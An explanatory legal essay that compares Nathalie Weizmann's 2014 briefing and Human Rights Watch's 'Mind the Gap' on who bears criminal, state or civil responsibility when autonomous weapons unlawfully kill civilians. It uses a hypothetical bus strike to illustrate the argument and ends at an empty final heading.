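# Nathalie Weizmann on Who Answers for Harm Caused by Autonomous Weapons

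## The briefing and the law it applies

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When a soldier unlawfully kills a civilian, courts have settled ways of dealing with the soldier, the soldier's superior officers and the state that sent them. It is less clear who answers for the killing when the weapon selected the target. Lawyers speak of an accountability gap when someone has suffered unlawful harm and the law can hold nobody responsible.

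Nathalie Weizmann, a lawyer who works on the law of armed conflict, addressed this problem in *Autonomous weapon systems under international law*, which the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights published in November 2014 as Academy Briefing No. 8. She wrote it in her personal capacity while at Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute. Milena Costas Trascasas contributed, and the library catalogue of Geneva's Graduate Institute lists the briefing as Weizmann and Costas Trascasas (2014). Just Security, an online law and security forum, lists Weizmann as a member of its Board of Editors.

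The 27-page briefing covers five subjects, according to Geneva Academy's project page, *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*: the law on when one state may use force against another, the law of policing, the law of war, the duty of states to review new weapons before using them, and accountability under domestic and international law. In the last main part, on accountability, Weizmann found many routes to responsibility, each hard to use. Human Rights Watch's "Mind the Gap", published five months later in April 2015, went further, arguing that no person would answer for the harm and that states should therefore ban the weapons.

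### Which weapons

Weizmann writes about weapons that select and attack targets "without a human override". Human Rights Watch covers a somewhat wider class, which it calls "fully autonomous weapons".

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Bonnie Docherty wrote with help from students at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it operates without human input. Docherty counted out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively absent. Her examples were an operator who has no time to override the computer's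 decision and a single operator supervising a swarm of dozens of aircraft. Later publications put this idea into the definition itself. Human Rights Watch (2014) wrote of weapons that fire "without meaningful human involvement", and by "Mind the Gap" the phrase had become "meaningful human control", as JURIST's *HRW concerned over accountability for fully autonomous weapons* (2015) reported.

Read literally, Weizmann's wording excludes a swarm of forty armed drones with one operator and one stop button, because an override exists. Human Rights Watch would include the swarm if the operator could not realistically use the button. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, took the same view. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he pointed out that a robot may decide in nanoseconds, on information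 its supervisor cannot access. This matters for responsibility because a prosecutor would probably look first at the operator, even if the button was useless.

Weizmann wrote in 2014 that no weapon then in service was believed to select and attack targets autonomously. That depended on how one defined "autonomous". Since 1980 the US Navy had been fitting its ships with the Phalanx, a gun that finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself. Human Rights Watch classed such defences as "automatic" because, in its view, an automatic machine runs a set sequence in a structured setting, while an autonomous one can cope with an open setting.

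The line has since become harder to draw. Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Lieber Institute in March 2026, described loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which circle over an area and use AI to detect and attack targets once preset conditions are met. Mako placed them somewhere between supervised and full autonomy. He reported that armed forces had already used most technologies of this kind in conflict, with drones deployed in Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Pakistan.

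### What such a weapon might do wrong

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that do not discriminate between civilians and military targets. Heyns gave an example in which an autonomous weapon would have to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. The law also forbids attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

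Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage before attacking, and to hold back if the harm would be excessive. A target's value changes from moment to moment in a conflict, and military lawyers explain the test with notions like "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander". Heyns left open whether anyone could turn these notions into a computer program. Attackers must also take precautions by verifying the target, choosing the less harmful means where feasible, and calling off the attack if, for example, civilians turn up.

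Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could never comply with these rules. Heyns was less sure and thought that a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply.

An attack may kill civilians and still be lawful, because proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand. In that case there is no unlawful act for anyone to answer for, so the accountability problem arises only when an attack breaks a rule.

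### An act and a state of mind

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove both an act and a mental element, meaning a state of mind such as intent or knowledge, so a breach is not by itself a war crime. Mako notes that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires both elements.

A criminal conviction blames a person, and people deserve that blame for what they meant to do or knew they were doing. Suppose one gunner shells a market on purpose, and another aims at a barracks but hits the same market. The same civilians die in both cases, but only the first gunner meant to kill them.

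With an ordinary gun, the act and the state of mind usually belong to the same person. An autonomous weapon selects the victim itself, but it has no mind that a court could find guilty. A prosecutor therefore has to look further back for a human being, such as the programmer, commander or operator, who contributed to the attack with the required state of mind. This is easy when a commander launches the weapon at a village so that it will kill the villagers, because the commander has used it as a tool, much like a rifle. It is hard when everyone involved meant to attack lawfully or was merely careless.

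### Four kinds of responsibility

Direct responsibility is criminal liability for committing, ordering, planning or assisting a crime. It depends on the accused's actions and state of mind.

Command responsibility is also criminal, but it concerns a failure to act. It has four elements:

- a superior had effective control over a subordinate;
- the subordinate committed a crime or was about to;
- the superior knew of it or had reason to know (some texts say "should have known");
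- the superior failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime or to punish it.

The superior need not have ordered or wanted the crime. But the doctrine assumes that the subordinate can commit a crime, so it is awkward to apply when the "subordinate" is a machine.

State responsibility, which is not criminal, requires a breach of international law and attribution of the conduct to the state. Conduct is attributed to a state when it counts as the state's own, as the conduct of its armed forces normally does. The state must then answer for the breach and make reparation, whether or not any individual has been convicted.

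Civil liability means having to compensate a victim who sues in a national court. The defendant might be the company that made the weapon. The claim might rest on negligence, or on product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product without proof of carelessness. But the victim has to bring the case and find a court that will hear it.

Because the tests differ, a state can owe reparation for an attack even if no individual committed a crime. Someone who says there is an accountability gap may therefore mean that nobody can go to prison, or may be making the much broader claim that no person or state is legally responsible.

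### Where the idea of a gap came from

The idea began in philosophy. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, credit the phrase "the responsibility gap" to a 2004 article by Matthias. Later authors kept returning to the argument about weapons that Sparrow made in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

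Sparrow thought the programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but that harm can occur without negligence on their part. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. And a system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. He compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and answers for it. Sparrow accepted that reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for its choice.

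The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires something that can suffer in a way we would find morally compelling. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not responsible enough to bear the blame themselves.

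This argument against using the weapons depends on a further premise, that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow defended this as the least respect we owe an enemy, and added that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allowed for accidents, but objected to a weapon whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to identify anyone responsible.

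Sparrow was writing about ethics and did not claim that courts would be unable to convict anyone. He granted that an army could stipulate that the commanding officer is responsible, but objected that the officer might then be punished for something beyond the officer's control. The machines he described are also far more sophisticated than the legal definitions require. They form and revise their own beliefs and act on their own ends. He wrote that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A munition that dives on whatever matches a stored pattern may meet Weizmann's definition and still be much less sophisticated than the machines Sparrow described.

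In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch extended the argument to law, quoting Sparrow on the programmer and adding legal obstacles. It argued that a programmer would be criminally liable only for causing the unlawful act intentionally. A commander might not see the danger before deployment, could not reprogram the weapon in the middle of an operation, and could not meaningfully punish it afterwards. A manufacturer was unlikely to sell weapons if it faced strict liability for every unlawful use, and civilian victims, often poor and displaced, could hardly be expected to sue in a foreign court. Human Rights Watch concluded that there was "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility", which would weaken deterrence and deny victims retribution. It conceded, however, that a commander who recklessly deployed a weapon knowing it might act unlawfully against civilians would probably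 be liable under command responsibility. Even on this account, then, the size of the responsibility gap depends on how often commanders will have known of such a risk beforehand.

Heyns brought the idea to the UN Human Rights Council in April 2013, in a report that Weizmann later drew on. He wrote of a "potential accountability gap or vacuum", and traced it to the number of people involved: programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the system, and political leaders. He observed that if a commander can answer for a human subordinate who acts independently, it might seem that a commander can answer for a robot too. But he left open whether commanders could understand the complex programming well enough to warrant criminal liability, and said it would be important to settle this.

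Heyns argued that if every candidate for responsibility is inappropriate or impractical, whoever uses the weapon enjoys impunity. He concluded that if a weapon's nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for its consequences, its use should be considered unethical and unlawful, "as an abhorrent weapon".

Heyns supported the second step by citing Sparrow and a chapter on robot ethics, but no treaty, so it reads better as a proposal about what the law should be than as a report of what it was. The argument also applies only to weapons for which responsibility is impossible, and Heyns went on to list ways of making it possible. States could assign responsibility before each use, or split it among those who might bear it. They could install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use, and they could amend the rules on command responsibility. Heyns asked for national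 moratoria until there was an international policy, whereas Human Rights Watch had asked for a ban. He also suggested putting more weight on state responsibility than on individual responsibility, except where a non-state armed group used the weapon.

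## Weizmann: many routes to responsibility, each hard to use

Weizmann begins with individuals. A person who deploys, programs or manufactures an autonomous weapon system, or commands those who deploy it, could be criminally liable for an unlawful attack. In each case the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused acted with intent or knowledge.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it, or if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Suppose a soldier wants to destroy tanks on a road and sends out a weapon that destroys every vehicle there, knowing that civilians are driving on it. The second half of the definition covers the civilian deaths, even if the soldier cares only about the tanks. It does not clearly cover a soldier who knows only that the weapon sometimes makes mistakes.

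### Programmers, commanders and companies

Programmers are further removed from the attack, and Weizmann notes a disagreement about whether they are responsible. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, rejected as "spurious" the suggestion that designers might have to answer for war crimes, at least where they had not specifically designed the weapon to commit one. They placed responsibility on those who knowingly use the weapon and on their superiors.

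Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, gave programmers a larger part. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), he called for clearer rules on the accountability of those who produce and program such systems. He pointed out that humans always play some role, if only in building and programming the weapon. He also thought it more reasonable to expect respect for the law from someone building a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on the battlefield. It would be odd to rely on programmers for compliance with the law and then excuse them when compliance fails.

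The two sides disagree less than the word "spurious" suggests, because Schmitt and Thurnher thought it self-evident that someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable. The harder case is a programmer who finds that the software mistakes buses for troop carriers in heavy rain, but says nothing so that the weapon ships on time. That programmer would not be accountable under their test, because nobody designed the weapon to commit a crime.

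That conclusion seems hasty. A court could ask whether the programmer assisted a crime, though courts have used different tests for this. The Rome Statute requires that the assistant acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only knowledge that the help would assist it. The silent programmer would be easier to convict under the tribunal's test. But both tests require a crime to assist, and there may be none if the soldiers who launched the weapon didn't know about the fault.

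On the responsibility of commanders, Weizmann reports an analogy between weapons and human subordinates. Heyns had raised it, with doubts, in his report to the UN Human Rights Council. Weizmann does not adopt the analogy, and one difficulty with it is that a weapon cannot commit a crime.

Schmitt and Thurnher extend responsibility to commanders without the analogy. They treat the person who programmed or launched the weapon as the subordinate and apply the ordinary rules of command responsibility to that person's superior. This works only if the human subordinate committed a crime.

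Weizmann also considers crimes by companies. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so a case against a manufacturer would have to go to a national court. Countries differ on whether a company can commit a crime. Where it can, the prosecutor usually still has to prove a state of mind, which often means showing what senior managers knew. Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that making such a weapon involves a vast number of people, and that probably none of them understands how all the components interact. One engineer may know that a sensor performs badly in rain, while a sales manager knows that the customer fights in a rainy country. The company then has both facts, but it may be impossible to find one person who put them together.

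### The state's duty to make reparation

State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties in proving a guilty mind. The general rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts regularly rely on them.

An army's use of an autonomous weapon is seldom difficult to attribute to the state. The army's conduct counts as the state's even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. This holds even if the weapon chose the target, because soldiers decided to launch it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on targeting, likewise makes a party to an armed conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

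A state that commits a breach must stop it if it is continuing, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can take three forms. Restitution restores the situation that existed before, which is possible for a seized building but not for a dead passenger. Compensation is money for damage that has a financial value. Satisfaction covers injury that money cannot repair, and may be an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology.

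Most breaches of international law require no proof of intent, but this depends on the rule. The rule of distinction, for example, prohibits making civilians "the object of attack". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand this principle when they treat unreliability as a violation of it. If that is right, an attack aimed at a tank does not automatically break the rule if it kills civilians instead. The victims' lawyers would then need to find another breach, most likely a failure to take feasible precautions.

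A victim also normally depends on a government to bring the claim, because the 2001 articles mainly concern duties between states. That government may have military or diplomatic reasons not to. If a state kills its own citizens in a civil war, no foreign government has lost citizens of its own. Other states can sometimes object on behalf of the international community, but they rarely have much incentive to.

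### Civil suits

A civil suit lets the victim act without waiting for a prosecutor or a government. One difficulty Weizmann sees is that courts have hardly tested product liability on autonomous weapons. A claimant would have to show that the weapon was defective, and it is not obvious what counts as a defect in a machine whose maker warned the buyer that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. An army that bought the weapon after such a warning looks more responsible than the manufacturer, but the army is not the defendant in a product liability case.

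Her other concern is that most victims would have to sue abroad, in the country of the army or the manufacturer. Heyns had raised both concerns with the UN Human Rights Council. A family in a war zone would need a foreign lawyer, money for experts and technical evidence held by the other side, and the state may have immunity. Even a generous liability rule would help the family little if they could not get to court.

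### What the users knew

Two of Weizmann's practical worries affect nearly all these routes, because they are about limits on what anyone could have known before the attack. Users cannot easily understand how such a complex system works, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of the situations it will encounter.

The first worry has become more pressing with newer systems. Human Rights Watch now points to AI weapons whose decisions may come from opaque "black box" processes, which makes it hard to hold an operator criminally liable for them. But complexity alone does not excuse a user. A pilot can know that a missile homes in on heat without understanding its circuit boards. Likewise, a commander needs to know what the weapon will attack and where it tends to fail, and not understanding the code is a defence only if it keeps the commander from knowing those things.

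Testing is supposed to supply that knowledge, but it may supply little of it. Suppose a weapon could encounter twenty conditions, such as rain, smoke or a damaged sensor, each either present or absent. These could combine in more than a million ways, and 1,000 trials, each of a different combination, would cover about a tenth of one percent of them.

Suppose also that the weapon makes no mistakes in those 1,000 trials. By a standard statistical rule, the testers can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If an army lets the weapon assess 2,000 civilian vehicles, an error rate just below that limit would still mean about six misidentifications on average. The limit holds only if the trials resembled conditions in the war, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers never thought of.

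### Could a state plead force majeure?

Weizmann still worries that a state might escape its duty of reparation by pleading force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control caused the breach. That plea seems to fit a weapon whose behavior nobody can fully predict.

The United Nations articles make force majeure a hard plea to win. Article 23 requires an event that is irresistible or unforeseen, is beyond the state's control, and makes it "materially impossible" to perform the obligation. A state also loses the plea if its own conduct brought the situation about or if it had assumed the risk.

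The requirement of impossibility is the biggest obstacle. A state that sends an autonomous weapon down a road used by civilians could have kept its obligation by not sending it, or by closing the road first. Those choices might have made the operation harder, but extra difficulty is not enough. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, between New Zealand and France, the tribunal held that the test was "absolute and material impossibility" and rejected France's plea. An unforeseen event must also not have been easy to foresee, and a state can hardly call misidentification unforeseeable if it sometimes happened in the state's own tests of the weapon.

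Older cases of military error support the same conclusion. In October 1915 German airmen bombed La Chaux-de-Fonds in neutral Switzerland, and in April 1917 a French airman bombed Porrentruy, another Swiss town. In both cases the attacking country blamed the bombing on its airmen's negligence and promised to punish them and make reparation. In 1906 a bullet fired from a French warship during rifle practice killed an American naval officer in the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United States accepted that this was an accident but argued that the French officers had not taken proper precautions, and it obtained reparation.

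A plea of force majeure can sometimes succeed. States have accepted it where bad weather forced a military aircraft into another country's airspace. The two exceptions are also narrower than they first appear. A state that contributed to the event unwittingly and in good faith can still rely on the plea, and a state assumes a risk only if it does so unequivocally towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Buying an unpredictable weapon might not be enough for that. If enemy hackers seized control of a well-protected weapon and turned it on a village, the state that launched it would have a serious argument. Its argument would be much weaker if the weapon's own software made an ordinary mistake, so Weizmann's worry seems overstated on this point. A state would do better to argue that the attack broke no rule, since it would then have no breach to excuse.

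### An illustration: the bus

In an example that is not Weizmann's, a commander orders an operator to launch an autonomous weapon against armoured vehicles on a country road. The weapon instead destroys a civilian bus and kills the passengers. Who could be held responsible for the deaths depends on what the people involved knew.

| Route | The operator intended it | The commander had reports of earlier misidentifications | No one foresaw it |
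|---|---|---|---|
| Direct responsibility | The operator | The commander, if the reports made such a strike practically certain | Nobody |
| Command responsibility | The commander, after failing to prevent or punish a crime that he knew or had reason to know of | Probably nobody, since no subordinate committed a crime | Nobody |
| Corporate crime | Nobody, unless the company knowingly helped | The company, if it knew of the fault and national law allows the charge | Nobody |
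| State responsibility | The state | The state, very probably | The state, but only if the attack broke a rule |
| Civil liability | The operator or the state, if a court will hear the case | The same defendants, and the manufacturer if the weapon was defective | The manufacturer, if the weapon was defective and the law does not require fault |

The first version is the easy case because the operator used the weapon as a tool. The state must make reparation even if the operator acted against orders.

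In the second version, the commander's liability depends largely on what the reports contained. If they showed that the weapon could not tell a bus from a troop carrier, and the commander knew that buses used the road, the case resembles one described by Schmitt and Thurnher. They wrote that an operator who uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, in an area where the two mix, commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does a commander who orders it. If the reports instead described two mistakes in a thousand attacks, the commander knew of a risk. Lawyers dispute how far the law punishes recklessness, so it is unclear whether taking such a risk is enough for a conviction. The state has a weaker defence than the commander, because the reports are good evidence that it should have taken more precautions, such as watching the road before the launch.

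In the third version, no one can be convicted, and the passengers' families may not have a claim against the state either. If the commander took every feasible precaution and reasonably expected the weapon to hit only armoured vehicles, the attack was probably lawful, and there is no accountability gap. There would be a gap if the army carelessly broke a rule on precautions, no individual had the state of mind required for a crime, and no government was willing to press the claim.

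### Would a conditional ban close the gap?

Weizmann's main remedy is a ban on deploying systems whose behaviour is "neither foreseeable nor subject to effective human control", which she argues would remove any accountability gap.

The proposal is attractive because it moves the unlawful act from the strike to the launch. A person decided to deploy the weapon, and a court can ask what that person knew about it at the time. If the weapon was banned, the state would have breached the ban simply by using it. Individuals would be criminally liable only if the ban, or a national law implementing it, made deployment a crime.

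Read literally, though, the ban applies only to a system whose behaviour is both unforeseeable and beyond effective human control. A system that is foreseeable but beyond human control would remain lawful, as would one that is unpredictable but under human control. Weizmann may well have meant to require both foreseeability and control, in which case the ban would need to cover any system that lacks either one.

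Landmines show why the difference matters. An anti-personnel mine is very predictable, since it explodes when someone steps on it, but soldiers cannot control whom it kills after they lay it. A ban on weapons that fail both conditions would not cover it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which acts as a guardian of the law of war, recalls that states first restricted such mines and later agreed to prohibit them completely because of their indiscriminate effects.

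Even the stricter version would not remove every gap, because "foreseeable" can refer to errors in general or to a particular attack. The army in the testing example can foresee that the weapon may wrongly attack a few of the 2,000 civilian vehicles, but not which ones or when. That general knowledge might be enough to call the weapon's behaviour foreseeable and allow its use. But a prosecutor needs to prove what a particular person knew about a particular attack, and an error rate does not prove that the commander knew this weapon would attack this bus. The weapon could therefore satisfy the condition and still kill people in an attack for which no one is criminally liable.

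Effective control has a similar weakness. A supervisor who could have stopped the attack but reacted two seconds too late had control, but was careless at most, so the mental element is still missing.

A lawmaker could respond by demanding much more exact foresight. But if tests cover only a tiny fraction of real situations, as Weizmann argues, hardly any complex system could meet that standard, and the conditional ban would be nearly total. It would be fairer to say that her remedy would shrink the gap, and that how much would depend on how strictly states applied it.

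ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) still takes this general approach, calling for an international instrument that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the others. States have not agreed on one. The law of war already applies to every weapon, but no binding international law has been made specially for autonomous ones. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, overstates this when it writes that no binding international law governs their use.

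### Four other ways to assign responsibility

Weizmann lists four alternatives for cases where nobody clearly answers, several of which Heyns had also suggested.

The first is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. For example, a named commander might sign for the weapon before each mission. This would at least stop officers from blaming each other afterwards, and it would work well for compensation, because people and states can agree to pay for harm that was not their fault. It would work less well in criminal law, because a signature does not show that the commander knew the weapon would attack the bus. Convicting a commander who did not know would be the scapegoating that Sparrow objected to. States have accepted a general version of the idea. In 2019 a UN group of government experts adopted eleven guiding principles, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights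 and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) lists one of them as the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. Under this principle, states should keep humans responsible, but it does not specify which human.

The second alternative is to divide responsibility among the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and the others involved. Weizmann objects to this in a footnote. A civil court could divide damages by ordering the manufacturer to pay 60% and the state 40%. But if four people were each slightly careless, their combined carelessness would not amount to an intent to kill, and a criminal court would have to acquit all four.

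Due diligence standards, the third alternative, would set out the care that people must take when they develop and use the weapon. A standard might require a manufacturer to test it in rain and report any faults, or require a commander to read those reports before a launch. This would help the families on the bus, because it is easier to prove that a company skipped a required test than to argue about what a careful company would have done. However, the standards would have to keep pace with the technology, and a company that met all of them would have a strong defence to a negligence claim.

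The last is to fit the weapon with recording devices. These would help most in the second version of the bus example, where a record of the warnings on the commander's screen could settle what the commander knew. They might also show that the operator had deliberately chosen settings that would include the bus. If no one foresaw the attack, the recordings would show that instead. An army would also have to keep the recordings safe and hand them over, which it may be reluctant to do when they incriminate its officers.

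## Human Rights Watch: no person would answer, so ban the weapons

Bonnie Docherty drew a bleaker conclusion than Weizmann from much of the same law in *Mind the Gap* (2015), a 38-page report for Human Rights Watch. She wrote it with students at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and timed it for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that April. Human Rights Watch was then coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the report is advocacy as well as legal analysis.

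### Why a person has to answer

Docherty starts with the purposes of accountability. Punishment deters crime, because people who expect to be punished have a reason not to offend. It also gives victims retribution. A criminal acts as if the victim's rights don't matter, and a court publicly rejects that view by convicting him. Docherty considers compensation valuable but doesn't accept it as a substitute. She therefore focuses on personal accountability, by which she means the accountability of individual people and companies.

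Docherty concedes that lawyers could assign responsibility "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. But a state that makes reparation may change its conduct without any individual being punished for the deaths. Convicting named people, unlike a payment from the treasury, also separates the guilty from everyone else. Docherty thinks this discourages victims from blaming a whole nation, which helps former enemies to reconcile.

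Docherty finds support for her premise in treaties. The Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I oblige states to prosecute the gravest war crimes, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy. But the duty to prosecute doesn't quite cover the cases she is concerned with, because without a guilty mind there is no war crime. She therefore uses "criminal act" for conduct that would be a crime if someone did it with intent. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2015) quoted her as saying that a weapon's acts could "rise to the level of war crimes if a person carried them out".

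That comparison works well for Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which bombs surrendering soldiers for a reason. It works less well for a weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because a human gunner who made the same honest mistake would not be a war criminal either. Docherty objected in the press release that words like "accident" and "glitch" would trivialize such deaths. That may be true, but it does not show that a human who caused the same deaths would have gone to prison.

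### The criminal case

Docherty rules out the weapon itself as a defendant because it cannot form an intent, international courts try only human beings, and a machine can neither suffer from punishment nor learn from it. In ordinary war, a soldier who murders a prisoner can go to prison, but when a fully autonomous weapon selects the victim, there is no person who made that choice to put on trial.

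The person who deployed the weapon is the obvious one to hold responsible instead. Docherty thinks it makes no difference whether this person is described as a commander with a robot soldier or an operator with a piece of equipment. The commander did not order the particular attack, and the operator probably did not foresee it. Either would be directly responsible only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime, such as killing civilians. She applies the same analysis to programmers and manufacturers.

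Elsewhere in the report she allows that knowledge of the coming crime might be enough, which fits the Rome Statute's definition of intent better. But even a guilty user might escape conviction. The operator and the programmer both give the weapon something like orders, so each can blame the other, and a prosecutor would have to prove whose instructions led to the attack.

That leaves command responsibility, the liability of superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Docherty treats the weapon as the subordinate and finds four obstacles to holding its superior liable.

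A superior is liable for a subordinate's crime only if the subordinate committed every element of the offence, including the mental element. A machine has no mind, so it cannot commit the underlying crime. This obstacle alone would defeat the charge, but Docherty raises three others in case a court rejects it. Schmitt and Thurnher's approach avoids this obstacle only where a human subordinate has committed a crime.

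**Too little knowledge.** A commander would actually know of an unlawful strike in advance only if the weapon reported its targets before attacking. But if someone could review and veto those targets, the weapon would not be fully autonomous in Docherty's sense. More often, the question would be whether the commander had reason to know. In *Strugar* (2008), the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this requires information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". A commander is not liable for carelessly failing to look for such information.

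Docherty asks how this standard would apply to machines. Does a report that one weapon attacked a bus put the commander on notice about that weapon alone, or about every weapon running the same program? If a weapon has confused civilians with soldiers, is that a warning that it may also misjudge proportionality? Her first question seems easier than she suggests, because two weapons with identical software will probably make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one soldier's crime reveals little about the next soldier. The second is harder, and a software update could make old reports a poor guide to how a weapon will behave.

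Punishing a machine is pointless, so only the commander's duty to prevent attacks remains. But the commander has little ability to prevent them, because the weapon may fire before a human can react, which is one reason armies want it, and its designers may have built it to keep fighting when it loses its radio link. Docherty adds that judges who know little about robotics may hesitate to reject a commander's claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

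In a footnote she acknowledges that a commander could always prevent the crime by not deploying the weapon, but she argues that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would undermine the advantages of having it. That is fair for a weapon with a clean record, but a commander who has alarming reports about a weapon can clearly prevent the next attack by not deploying it.

The superior must have had **effective control**, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Formal rank is not enough. A commander who cannot call off an attack because of a broken link or a programming error lacks that ability for as long as the problem lasts. This obstacle adds little to the previous one because it depends on nearly the same facts.

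### Before anyone is on notice

If a human soldier with a clean record murders civilians, the commander may be innocent, but the soldier can still stand trial. But when a new weapon with no history of problems unlawfully attacks civilians, neither the weapon nor the commander can be held responsible. Docherty calls this an "accountability-free period" and points out that the weapon could attack unlawfully repeatedly before any human had a duty to stop it.

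The length of this period would depend on how quickly the army investigated its strikes and passed on the findings. If an army rarely checked whom its weapons had killed, its commanders would remain ignorant, and the rule that carelessness is not enough for criminal liability would protect them. This seems to be the most troubling part of Docherty's argument about criminal law, because it gives armies a reason not to investigate their strikes.

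### Suing in American courts

Civil courts can hold defendants liable for mere carelessness, so Docherty considers whether they could fill the gap. She looks mainly at United States law. American courts have a reputation for favouring people who sue, and American companies are among the leaders in the technology, so she reasons that victims who fail there will probably fail elsewhere. She finds similar immunities in Britain and Canada.

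The US government is immune from civil suits unless it consents to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many claims, but three exceptions would probably keep the military immune:

- The discretionary function exception covers policy choices, which would probably include choosing an autonomous weapon and deciding where to use it.
- The combatant activities exception covers fighting in wartime, even if nobody has formally declared war.
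- The foreign country exception covers claims that arise abroad, even if officials planned the conduct in the United States.

In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the combatant activities exception barred the claim against the government and also protected the manufacturers.

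*Koohi* is an awkward example for Docherty because its immunity has little to do with autonomy. Sailors decided to fire at the airliner, and the families still lost. She can still say that civil suits will not make up for the missing criminal defendant. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay the families $61.8 million to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The claim between states got the families money where a private suit had failed, but nobody took the blame, which is Docherty's complaint about relying on states.

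Manufacturers have a further defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter crash that killed a serviceman. It protects a contractor if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor did not deliberately hide a danger that the government was unaware of. Docherty expects armed forces to take a large part in designing autonomous weapons, so the defence would usually apply. It would not protect a company that sold an off-the-shelf design, or one that knew its software misidentified buses as troop carriers and did not tell the government. Such a company could still rely on the immunity for combat, which a court has extended to the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwaiti-Saudi border.

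Even without immunity, a claimant would still have to prove a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer that they were defective, because sound brakes do not fail. But a civilian's death is not enough for a court to infer that a weapon malfunctioned, because the law of war permits some civilian deaths in attacks on military targets. American courts also appear not to have applied this doctrine to software.

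The claimant could argue instead that the design was unreasonably dangerous. One test is whether the product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect, but courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test. Another weighs the product's risks against its benefits and considers safer alternatives. A new kind of weapon would have few alternatives to compare it with, and the manufacturer would count saving friendly soldiers' lives as a benefit. The government might also withhold the technical evidence as a state secret.

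### Why not simply pay the victims?

A legislature could avoid these obstacles by paying victims without asking who was at fault, as the United States does for people injured by vaccines. Docherty doubts that many governments would agree to this, or that autonomous weapons have the social value that justifies such schemes for vaccines.

Her main objection, which follows from her premise, is that a scheme that doesn't determine who was at fault cannot condemn anyone and, she thinks, would deter little. Her point about condemnation is stronger than her point about deterrence, because a state that had to pay for every wrongful death would have some financial reason to be careful.

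### From obstacles to a ban

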